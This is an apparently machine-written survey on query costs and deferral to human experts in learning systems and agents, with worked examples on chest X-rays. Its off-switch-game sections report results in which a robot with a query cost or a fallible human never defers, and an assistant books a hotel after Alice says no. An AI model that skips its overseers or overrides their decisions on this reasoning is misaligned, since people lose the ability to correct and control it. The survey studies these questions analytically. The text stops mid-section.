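# Query costs and the underuse of human oversight in agents that can defer or ask for help

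## Systems that can pay to consult a human

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from hand-written rules. Some learned systems can hand a decision to a person, ask someone a question in the middle of a task, or request a human label for an example and then train on it. Each of these acts is a query, and the person who answers is the expert. Queries take up the expert's time, so designers often give the system a penalty for each one, called the query cost, in the same units as the loss from a wrong decision. If the designer sets the query cost wrongly, or sets it correctly but trains the system badly, the system may ask too seldom or too often.

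Chest X-rays illustrate the problem. A model can label each image normal or abnormal, or send it to a radiologist instead. An evidence review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reports that between 1% and 20% of chest radiographs show any pathology. Radiologists, who are in short supply, therefore spend most of their reading time on normal images. How far a machine could take over that work is still debated in Britain, where Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) ask in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* whether it could do so without human involvement.

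### Four ways of asking

| Setup | What the system asks for | When | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining (selective prediction) | Nothing specific: it declines the case | Before deciding | The case leaves the system |
| Deferring (learning to defer) | A particular expert's decision on the whole case | Before deciding | The decision on this case |
| Asking in the middle of a task | A fact, a clarification or permission | During the work, perhaps several times | The rest of a task that the system still carries out |
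| Paying for a label or reward | The right answer for an example, or the score for an action | While the system is learning | Later decisions |

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes an abstaining model as one that assesses its own confidence and withholds a prediction when it is likely to make a mistake. The designer can control when the model abstains by setting penalties or limits. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reserves the name "learning to reject" for the version that assigns a penalty to each rejection and each error. In selective prediction, which uses limits, the designer either fixes the share of cases the model must decide and minimises its errors on them, or fixes a tolerable error rate and maximises the share. Neither version accounts for what a human then decides about a rejected case, such as a radiologist's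 reading of a rejected X-ray.

Deferral, unlike abstention, takes the expert's performance into account. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty for rejecting a case with the loss from the expert's own decision. They illustrate the difference with a skin-cancer detector that does badly on melanomas without pigment. An abstaining model would pass all of these to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the patient is better off with the model's unreliable prediction. In other cases the doctor may do better because they have information the model lacks, such as the patient's history. Madras and colleagues also proved that, once the designer adjusts the penalty, abstaining is equivalent to deferring to an expert whose loss is the same on every case.

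A system can ask a human a question in the middle of a task and then finish the task itself. An X-ray system that finds an odd shadow while drafting a report could ask the radiologist whether the patient has had surgery on that side, then complete the draft. It could also ask for permission before moving the patient to the front of the queue. Coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands over many steps, can ask in the same way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on tasks whose specifications have missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces. One database question concerns "quick pit stops" but never defines "quick". Many of these gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when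 it had only the written task. The agent therefore has to decide when to ask as well as what to ask, which a system that defers whole X-rays does not.

Unlike in the cases above, the benefit of paying for labels or rewards comes later. In active learning, the system picks unlabelled X-rays for a radiologist to label and then trains on the answers. Active reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to an agent that learns by trial and error from a reward, a numerical score for each action. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) let the agent observe a reward only if it pays a query cost, though the reward counts towards its total either way. They mention clinical trials, where the reward is the patient's outcome and observing it requires an expensive medical test. The agent pays after choosing its action, so the payment is worthwhile only if it improves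 later actions.

The oldest of these lines of work began with character-reading machines. In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow derived an optimal rule for rejecting doubtful characters, and his 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Rejected characters went to a rescan or to "manual inspection". *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) describes how research on abstention later branched into confidence thresholds, selective prediction, and methods that learn the predictor and the rejector as separate functions. Krueger and colleagues first presented active reinforcement learning at a 2016 workshop, and Madras and colleagues named learning to defer a year later. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends deferral to several experts and lists links from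 selective prediction to active learning and reinforcement learning. The most recent systems are language-model agents with a tool for asking questions, such as AskUserQuestion in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### The system loss

Comparing ways of using an expert requires a single measure that covers the machine and the expert together, called the system loss. It is the average over all cases of the loss from a wrong final decision, whoever made it, plus the query cost if the system asked the expert.

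Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the system into a classifier *h*, which labels the image, and a rejector *r*, which decides whether the classifier or the expert has the last word. Write *x* for the image, *y* for its correct label and *m* for the radiologist's reading. Write *s*(*x*) for the stakes, meaning what a wrong decision on that image costs, and *c* for a fixed query cost. Then a system loss of their kind is

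L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · s(x) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · ( s(x) · 1{m ≠ y} + c ) ]

Here E is the average over cases, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The rejector outputs 1 to defer and 0 to keep the case, so exactly one half of the sum applies to each image. The second half includes the expert's mistakes and the query cost, which applies even when the expert is right. Mozannar and Sontag's formula is more general. It lets the loss depend on the correct label, so that a missed pneumonia can count more than a false alarm, and it lets the query cost vary from image to image. Much of their theory, though, concerns the special case in which every error adds 1 to the loss and the query cost is zero.

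When a task involves many steps, losses and query costs are added up over all of them. Krueger and colleagues have the agent maximise its total reward minus its total query cost. For a coding agent, the total to minimise would be the loss from any faults in the finished program, plus *c* for each question it asked.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 images, 800 easy and 200 hard. The model would misread 8 easy images and 30 hard ones, while the radiologist would misread 4 easy images and 6 hard ones. Each error costs 100 and each query costs 1. If the model reads everything, it makes 38 errors, for a total cost of 3,800. If the radiologist reads everything, there are 10 errors and 1,000 queries, for a total cost of 2,000. Sending only the hard images to the radiologist results in 14 errors and 200 queries, for a total cost of 1,600, or 1.6 per image.

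### Coverage, calibration and the loss used in training

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself: 80% in the cheapest of those arrangements. A designer can limit coverage directly instead of setting a price on queries. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023), which also uses the example of pneumonia on chest X-rays, allows for a cap on the share of images sent to the radiologist, because the radiologist's time is limited. Lowering coverage prevents few machine errors relative to the number of cases handed over. Chow noted that rejection also removes cases the machine would have got right, and in the invented hospital the model would have read 170 of the 200 hard images correctly.

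The system has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong on each image, because real hospitals don't receive images sorted into easy and hard. A classifier typically produces a number between 0 and 1 for each possible label, and engineers treat the largest as its confidence. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If only 90% of the labels it gives with 99% confidence are correct, it will keep images that it should have sent to a human. Chow's rule rejects a case when confidence falls below a set threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this rule stops giving the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimated probabilities contain errors.

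Calibration alone is not enough, however. Suppose 5% of images are abnormal, and a model labels every image normal with 95% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help decide which images to send to a human because they are all the same.

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers some loss. The system loss has no such direction because an error is either there or not, and an image either goes to the radiologist or stays, so a tiny change to the model usually leaves the loss unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. Engineers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of labels, as if it were one more diagnosis, and train on an extended version of the usual classification loss. Besides the usual correct label, perhaps from a consensus of three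 or more radiologists, each training image also needs a reading by a single radiologist who had no part in that consensus.

The standard test of a surrogate is consistency, which means that minimising it yields the optimal rule given unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent when every error has a loss of 1 and the query cost is zero. In practice, training can still fall well short of the optimal rule. Mozannar and colleagues constructed a problem on which a linear classifier and a linear rejector (each draws one flat boundary through the data) could, together with the expert, make no errors, but the earlier methods they tried all failed to find a good pair. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a linear pair even slightly better than coin-flipping on every problem where an error-free pair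 exists, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problem that most theorists believe to be different, are equal.

### Asking too little and asking too much

A system under-queries when it does not ask in cases where asking would lower the system loss, computed with the true stakes and the true query cost. It over-queries when it asks in cases where asking would raise that loss. Both are judged against the optimal rule, which has the lowest system loss among all rules that use only what the system can observe before it asks. If a model misreads an image that the radiologist would have read correctly, but everything observable beforehand pointed to a safe reading, the model has not under-queried.

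In the invented hospital, deferring the 200 hard images prevents 24 errors, which saves 2,400, for 200 in query costs. A system that kept those images would be under-querying. Deferring the 800 easy images as well would be over-querying, because it would prevent only 4 more errors, saving 400, for another 800 in query costs. If the query cost fell to a quarter of its original value, deferring the easy images would cost 200 and still save 400. An unchanged system with 80% coverage, which was optimal at the original query cost, would then be under-querying.

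A low query rate is therefore not a fault in itself, and it can even be optimal to stop asking permanently. In the simplest problem that Krueger and colleagues study, an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average rewards, and each observation of a reward has a query cost. The agent's best strategy is to make observations for a while and then stop, because information loses value as the time left to use it runs out.

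Over-querying deserves the same care, because a system can look cautious while wasting most of its expert's day. Trinh and colleagues point out that using a coding agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. They score agents on the share of gaps their questions resolve and the share of questions that are relevant, and combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. This score penalizes both under-querying and over-querying, but it omits query costs and stakes, so it cannot show whether an agent asks too little or too much for a particular employer.

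These definitions refer to the "true" price because the price charged in training may differ from the value of the expert's time. Suppose the hospital's designer charges 15 per query when the radiologist's time is worth 1. Deferring the hard images then appears to cost 3,000 and save only 2,400, so even a perfectly trained system will keep all 1,000 images. At the true price, the hospital's total cost is 3,800, when it could have been 1,600.

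## The optimal rule for asking, and how stakes enter it

The system loss is an average over cases, and what the system does with one X-ray does not change the loss on the next. The optimal rule can therefore treat each case separately and choose whichever has the lower expected loss, deciding alone or asking. Only a cap on queries would make the cases depend on each other, because a query used on one image would then be unavailable for another.

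### From abstaining to deferring

Chow (1957) treated character reading as a statistical decision, with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. Let an error cost 1, a correct reading 0 and a rejection *c*, and let *p* be the probability of the most likely label. Choosing that label has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, while rejecting the case costs *c* for certain. Chow's rule is therefore to reject when

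1 − p > c

If *c* is 0.2 and the only labels are normal and abnormal, the system rejects an image when the probability of "abnormal" is between 0.2 and 0.8. If *c* is 0.5 or more, it never rejects an image, because the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time. The rule doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at *c* = 0.2, label probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.8.

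A rejected case costs *c* whatever happens to it next, but a deferred case costs *c* plus the loss from any mistake the expert makes. Write *e*_m for the probability that the model is wrong on a given case and *e*_h for the probability that the human expert is wrong on it, both judged from what the system can observe. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the optimal rule for this problem, which is to defer when

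e_m > e_h + c

In the invented hospital, an error costs 100 and a query costs 1, so *c*, the cost of a query relative to an error, is 0.01. On the hard images, the model is wrong 15% of the time and the radiologist 3%. The gap of 0.12 is well above 0.01, so the model should defer. On the easy images, the error rates are 1% and 0.5%. The gap of 0.005 is below 0.01, so the model should not defer.

A model's own doubt is therefore not enough to justify asking. An expert who does even worse than the model, as in the skin-cancer example, is not worth consulting even when queries are free. If the expert is equally reliable on every case, *e*_h is a constant, and the deferral rule becomes Chow's rule with a rejection cost of *c* + *e*_h. Madras and colleagues proved this equivalence between abstaining and deferring.

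### Weighing errors by their stakes

Both rules so far count every error as 1. If a wrong decision on a case costs *s* instead, the expected loss is *s* × *e*_m without a query and *s* × *e*_h + *c* with one. The system should ask when

s(e_m − e_h) > c

With a perfect expert, *e*_h is zero and the system should ask whenever its own error probability exceeds *c*/*s*. The error rate it can tolerate is therefore inversely proportional to the stakes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case, and setting that cost to *c*/*s* gives the same result.

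Suppose a model faces 990 routine cases with stakes of 1 and 10 severe cases with stakes of 100. On both kinds, the model is wrong 3% of the time and the expert 1% of the time. A query costs 0.05. Asking about a routine case reduces the expected loss by 1 × 0.02 = 0.02, less than the query cost. Asking about a severe case reduces it by 100 × 0.02 = 2, forty times the query cost. The optimal policy is therefore to ask about only the 10 severe cases.

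| Policy | Expected errors | Loss from errors | Query costs | System loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 30 | 59.7 | 0 | 59.7 |
| Ask on severe cases only | 29.8 | 39.7 | 0.5 | 40.2 |
| Always ask | 10 | 19.9 | 50 | 69.9 |

For a system trained to count all errors equally, asking saves 0.02 on every case, which is less than the query cost, so the system never asks. Compared with the right policy, it saves 0.5 in query costs but causes 20 in avoidable harm. The fault barely shows in the error rate, which is 3% instead of 2.98%.

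Changing the query cost can't fix this system, because it never asks when the cost is above 0.02 and asks about all 1,000 cases when the cost is below that. The expert's time is worth 0.05 per query, so always asking is even worse than never asking. Giving the system the correct average stakes doesn't help either, because it has to distinguish severe cases from the rest. The average is 1.99, which raises the apparent saving per query to only about 0.04, still less than 0.05.

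The stakes often also depend on the kind of mistake. Suppose an image has a 3% chance of showing pneumonia, and the loss is 100 for a missed pneumonia and 1 for a false alarm. Labelling the image normal has an expected loss of 3, and labelling it abnormal has an expected loss of 0.97. The model should choose "abnormal" even though that label is probably wrong, and a query can reduce the expected loss by at most 0.97. In general, the lowest expected loss that the system can reach without help replaces *s* × *e*_m.

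Research on deferral has mostly treated the stakes as equal across cases. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) studies a deferral loss that counts any machine error as 1, and its example of a deferral cost is a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed amount. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) gives a similar cost as a common choice and counts each expert error as 1.

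*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) is an exception. It multiplies each training example's loss by the cost of getting that example wrong. In the 1,000 cases above, the 10 severe ones would carry slightly more weight in total than the 990 routine ones. A designer who also includes a query cost must not multiply that cost by the same factor. Otherwise the query cost for a severe case rises from 0.05 to 5, which is more than the 2 that asking saves, and the system stops asking altogether.

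### Asking permission

The same comparison applies when an agent asks permission for an action that a human may veto. Write *U* for what the action is worth to the human compared with doing nothing, so that *U* is negative if the action is harmful. The agent doesn't know *U* but can assign probabilities to its possible values. Without asking, it does best to act if the average worth E[*U*] is positive and to do nothing otherwise. If it asks a human who knows *U* and vetoes exactly the harmful actions, the result is *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is not. Asking therefore gains

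E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) − c

Decision theorists call the first two terms together the value of information, which is how much the answer improves the decision on average.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant is unsure whether Alice would want an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18, a gain of 8 before any query cost. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, a gain of only 0.5. At a query cost of 1, the assistant should ask about the first hotel and book the second without asking.

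For an action the agent would otherwise take, the gain from asking, before subtracting the query cost, is the probability of harm times the average harm. This is 0.4 × 20 for the first hotel and 0.1 × 5 for the second. With a perfect expert, the stakes rule has the same form, *s* × *e*_m > *c*.

Confidence is also a poor guide to the value of asking. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that an action is worth 10, but there is a 1% chance that it does damage of 500. Acting has an expected value of 4.9, and asking first adds 5 by avoiding the possible damage. That is ten times the gain from asking about the second hotel, where the assistant was only 90% sure.

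### The off-switch game with a query cost

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this comparison to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, the human knows *U*, and asking is free.

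"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if asking is free and the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the robot's other options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either harmful or beneficial. This holds even if the robot is almost certain the action is good, because the human changes the outcome only when the change is an improvement.

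However, the advantage can be tiny, so any fixed query cost will outweigh it once the robot is confident enough. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the original results require free human feedback. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) added a cost for communication and found that a robot with no uncertainty about the human's preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain covers the cost.

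Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalise messages to the robot. But a system with no query cost will ask whenever the expert is even slightly better than it is. In the 1,000-case example it would always ask, at a system loss of 69.9. Their conclusion also depends on treating a robot that acts without asking as one that has disabled its off switch, but real systems can separate the two. A coding agent that edits a file without asking has not prevented its user from interrupting it, so a query cost can make it ask too little without giving it any reason to resist being stopped.

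### When the human can be wrong

A fallible human also removes the guarantee, even if queries are free. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculated the value of asking for any beliefs the robot might hold and any rate of human mistakes. For an action that the robot would otherwise take, their result, with a query cost added, comes to

gain from asking = harm prevented by correct vetoes − benefit lost to mistaken vetoes − c

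where the harm and the benefit are averages over everything that might happen. If the human approves every request without looking, the first two terms are zero and each query is a pure loss of *c*.

Neth applies this kind of calculation to the second hotel, which Alice will probably like. If the probability that her answer is misleading exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking. For the first hotel, which the assistant is much less sure she will like, the limit is about 31%. An expert who is wrong 2% of the time is therefore worth consulting about the first hotel but not the second.

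How much this matters for high-stakes decisions depends on whether people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. With their parameter for human error set to 10, the human chooses wrongly 38% of the time when the action is worth 5 more or less than doing nothing, and 0.7% of the time when the difference is 50. Under this model, asking about important decisions remains worthwhile. In Neth's example, the answer is equally likely to be misleading whatever is at stake. He mentions misheard speech, lying and self-deception as possible causes, and there is no obvious reason for these to become rarer as the stakes rise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model has limits too, giving the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch,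 however serious the consequences of a crash.

An agent might also treat the answer as advice instead of a binding decision. Free advice cannot lower the expected result for an agent that reasons correctly, because the agent can ignore it. But Neth shows that the assistant may then have no use for the answer. Suppose Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time and she says no to the second hotel. The assistant was so confident beforehand that it still expects the booking to be worth about 2.8, so it books anyway. No answer could have changed its decision, so any query cost would have been wasted. Booking anyway is sensible if the assistant's confidence was justified, but otherwise the assistant has overruled Alice because of its own mistake.

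The human may also reason perfectly but lack information that the system has. In an example of this from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version is installed. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, whereas running old code on the new system does little damage. Asking is free, but if the assistant always asks and the user can say only yes or no, the average payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, leaving every decision to the user is optimal. The expert's error probability *e*_h therefore depends partly on how much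 the question reveals.

### How the rule goes wrong in practice

The system that counted all errors equally failed because it had the wrong stakes, even though its error rates and query cost were right. Wrong error estimates can have the same effect. Suppose a model has the correct stakes for each of the 1,000 cases but reports 99% confidence when it is right only 97% of the time. On a severe case, it should ask for help if its error probability is above 1.05%, which is the expert's 1% plus 0.05/100. The model estimates its error probability at 1%, so it never asks for help on severe cases, although its actual error rate of 3% is above the limit. On routine cases the limit is 6%, which is higher than both the estimated and actual error rates, so the overconfidence changes nothing.

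Narasimhan and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from wrong estimates when every error costs 1. A system that applies the deferral rule to estimated probabilities has an excess loss, compared with the optimal rule, of at most

(1 + c) × (average error in the label probabilities) + 2 × (average error in the expert's estimated error rate)

where the first average adds up the errors over all the labels. If the stakes are 100 instead of 1, the limit is roughly 100 times as high, so high-stakes cases need the most accurate estimates. They are also the hardest to check. With a perfect expert and a query cost of 0.05, the tolerable error rate on a severe case is 1 in 2,000. A model at exactly that limit would make one mistake, on average, in 2,000 severe cases, and collecting that many would take 200,000 cases in all. Underconfidence has a cost too: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that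 overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones ineffective.

A wrong query cost may do less damage than either of these. If the stakes and error rates are right, any query cost between 0.02 and 2 leads to the right policy in the 1,000-case example. The true value is 0.05, so a designer who used half that value, or ten times it, would lose nothing. The range is this wide because there is a large gap between routine and severe cases. Where stakes vary continuously, some cases always fall near the threshold, and any error in the query cost changes the decision on a few of them. But asking and not asking have nearly the same expected loss in those cases, so small errors still do little damage.

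Even with the right stakes, estimates and query cost, training may fail to find the optimal rule. Narasimhan and colleagues show that two popular surrogate losses for deferral can underfit whenever the fixed query cost is above zero.

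## Asking when confidence is low, and the confident errors this misses

A designer can avoid training a rejector by having a trained classifier ask for help whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This is the usual form of selective prediction, and it requires no surrogate loss for deferral, no readings from the expert and no query cost. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, prefer it partly because costs are hard to set, and give the example of putting a price on disengaging a car's autopilot. But the classifier then asks about the cases with low confidence scores, which are not always the cases where it is often wrong or where a mistake does the most harm.

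### From a score to a threshold

For the confidence score, Geifman and El-Yaniv use the classifier's largest output number, which is the usual choice. They also tried running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varied. When the classifier decided 60% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. The score only has to rank the cases the model gets right above those it gets wrong, so it doesn't have to be a true probability.

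Each threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases the system decides. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold produces the risk–coverage curve. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named the trade-off that the curve shows. As coverage falls, risk also falls if the score ranks cases well, but stays the same if the score is random.

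To keep the risk below a target, the designer needs labelled cases that played no part in training. Simply choosing the threshold with the highest coverage among those that meet the target on these held-out cases is unsafe, because some thresholds meet it by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the cases by score and tries a threshold in the middle. From the number of accepted cases and the errors among them, it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. When there are no errors among *n* accepted cases, the bound *b* solves

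(1 − b)ⁿ = δ / (number of thresholds tried)

where δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With 5,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.001, the algorithm tries 13 thresholds, so it takes 943 accepted cases without a single error to guarantee a 1% error rate. Guaranteeing an error rate of 1 in 2,000, the limit for the severe cases in the earlier example, would take about 19,000.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. With a target error rate of 1%, the network classified 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it classified 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

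These targets limit the average error rate over all accepted images, whereas the optimal rule applies to each image separately. Raising the target from 4% to 5% increased coverage from 93.2% to 96.0%. The published figures imply that the network got about 40% of the additional images wrong. With a perfect expert, it should have asked about those images unless a query cost at least 40% as much as an error.

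### A subgroup with high confidence and many errors

Averages can also hide a group of cases on which the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays, and 100 of them are of children, who were rare in its training data.

| Images | Number | Model's confidence | Misread by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, clear | 700 | 99% | 7 |
| Adults, hazy | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Children | 100 | 99.5% | 30 |

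With a threshold of 90%, the model asks about the hazy images and decides the other 800. It misreads 37 of those, or 4.6%, which meets a 5% target, but 30 of the 37 are children's images. Raising the threshold to 99.2% increases the error rate, because the model then asks about every adult's image and decides only the children's, 30% of which it misreads. A calibration check over all 1,000 images would reveal little, since the average confidence is 95.3% and the accuracy is 92.3%.

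Suppose also that the radiologist makes no mistakes, an error costs 1 and a query costs 0.05.

| Policy | Queries | Errors | System loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 77 | 77 |
| Ask below 90% confidence | 200 | 37 | 47 |
| Ask below 99.2% confidence | 900 | 30 | 75 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Ask about hazy and children's images | 300 | 7 | 22 |

No threshold produces the last policy, although the system can detect from the image that the patient is a child. The best threshold asks too rarely about the children's images, while always asking wastes queries on the clear ones. If each error on a child added 10 to the loss instead of 1, the loss with the 90% threshold would rise to 317, and asking about everything would be far better.

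### Evidence from real groups

Real models can become confidently wrong about a group by learning a shortcut. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers five datasets where this happens. In one, the task is to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, in 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

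Jones and colleagues trained ordinary models without information about the groups, then tracked each group's accuracy as the threshold rose. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. The group with the lowest initial accuracy often missed out:

- On photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair colour, this group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- On the X-rays, on photographs of birds and on online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
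- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

They also compared each model with a reference that made the same number of correct and incorrect predictions but spread them over the groups at random. The models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group.

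A theorem in the same work explains the fall in accuracy on the face photographs. The margin of a prediction is the model's confidence if the prediction is right, and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. If a group's margins have a symmetric distribution that meets a mild condition on its shape, abstaining more raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in a group that starts below 50%, as the worst group in the face photographs did.

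Training to reduce loss on the worst-performing group largely solved the problem, and worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell. But this training requires group labels, which designers often lack. Jones and colleagues also left the loss from abstaining to future work, so their results show where the remaining errors are but don't give the system's overall loss.

Later work has found similar conflicts between accuracy and fairness. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, abstaining on uncertain cases raised an income-prediction model's accuracy from 78% to 83% but reduced fairness across demographic groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), also using income data, found that methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures.

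*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that predictive uncertainty tends to be highest in under-represented groups, so an agent that asks when unsure would ask about them more often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects that confidence-based abstention penalises small subgroups, and reserves abstention for cases where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. A model that has seen few examples of a group may be unsure and ask about most cases from that group, or rely on a shortcut and ask about almost none. A designer has to measure errors and queries within each group to find out which is happening.

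### When the cases change

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires the held-out cases and the later ones to come from the same distribution. Suppose the hospital in the last example opens a children's ward, and children's images rise from 10% to 30% of the total. With the threshold still at 90%, the error rate on the images the model decides rises from 4.6% to 11.3%, while the share it sends to the radiologist falls from 20% to 16%. A manager who monitored only the query rate would think the model was performing better.

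In this example, the scores still rank images within each group as well as before, but a change in the images themselves can also make the ranking worse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers on photographs with five levels of artificial corruption and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the change in the images grew, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve.

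Statistical guarantees can fail too. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), two kinds of guaranteed threshold broke their error limits in 9% to 30% of runs under a controlled shift. A cautious threshold that had to satisfy every group reduced this to 0% to 7%. But with an error limit of 10%, the classifier then decided only 2% of cases under one of the guarantees, down from 62%, and left the rest to the expert. This was partly because each group had only 200 cases for setting the threshold.

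*Certify or Refuse* (2026) sets out assumptions under which a guarantee can still hold after a shift in the data. A given input must have the same expected loss as before, and no kind of input may become more common by more than a fixed factor. A new scanner that produces images unlike any in the held-out set would violate the second assumption. The method also needs unlabelled cases from the new setting, and it may certify no threshold at all.

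### Handing over single steps

Language models assign a probability to each piece of text they produce, and designers can use these probabilities as a confidence score. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) uses them to decide when a small model should hand a step of a task to a larger model, so the expert here is a stronger model rather than a human. The small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The system calculates the action's perplexity, which in this work is the average negative log-probability of its pieces of text. If the perplexity is above a threshold, the larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

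Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 trial episodes to set the threshold so that the small model would ask for help an average of five times per episode. This sets a query budget but adds no penalty for each query. They then ran 400 episodes of ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per episode. As a baseline, they handed random steps to the larger model. The table shows the results with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the larger one.

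| Arrangement | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Random steps to the larger model | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| High-perplexity steps to the larger model | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| Larger model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Using perplexity to decide when to defer, the system matched the larger model's success rate at about a third of the cost. However, random deferral alone achieved 8.7 points of the 12.5-point gain over the small model. The other 3.8 points are not much more than statistical noise, since the two success rates have standard deviations of 2.6 and 1.1 points. Still, Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty did better than random choice in every combination of model and task.

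The timing of the queries may limit the benefit. The small model becomes less certain as it goes further wrong, so its queries on ALFWorld came disproportionately late in an episode. A late query may come after a mistake that can't be undone. It also takes more compute, because the larger model has to read a longer history. The system asked 3.6 times per episode instead of the intended five. Random deferral fell short by about as much, probably because help let more episodes finish before the step limit.

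On MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the small model Llama 4 Maverick did badly, and its uncertainty was of little use for deciding when to ask for help. Its queries were spread almost evenly over the episode. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest that it was too weak at the task for its confidence to be reliable. Handing steps to the larger model still doubled its success rate, because the larger model was so much better that its help was useful at almost any point.

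### Whether language models' confidence is good enough

Researchers often evaluate a confidence score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.68 on 2,411 ALFWorld steps, with GPT-5.2 judging which steps were correct.

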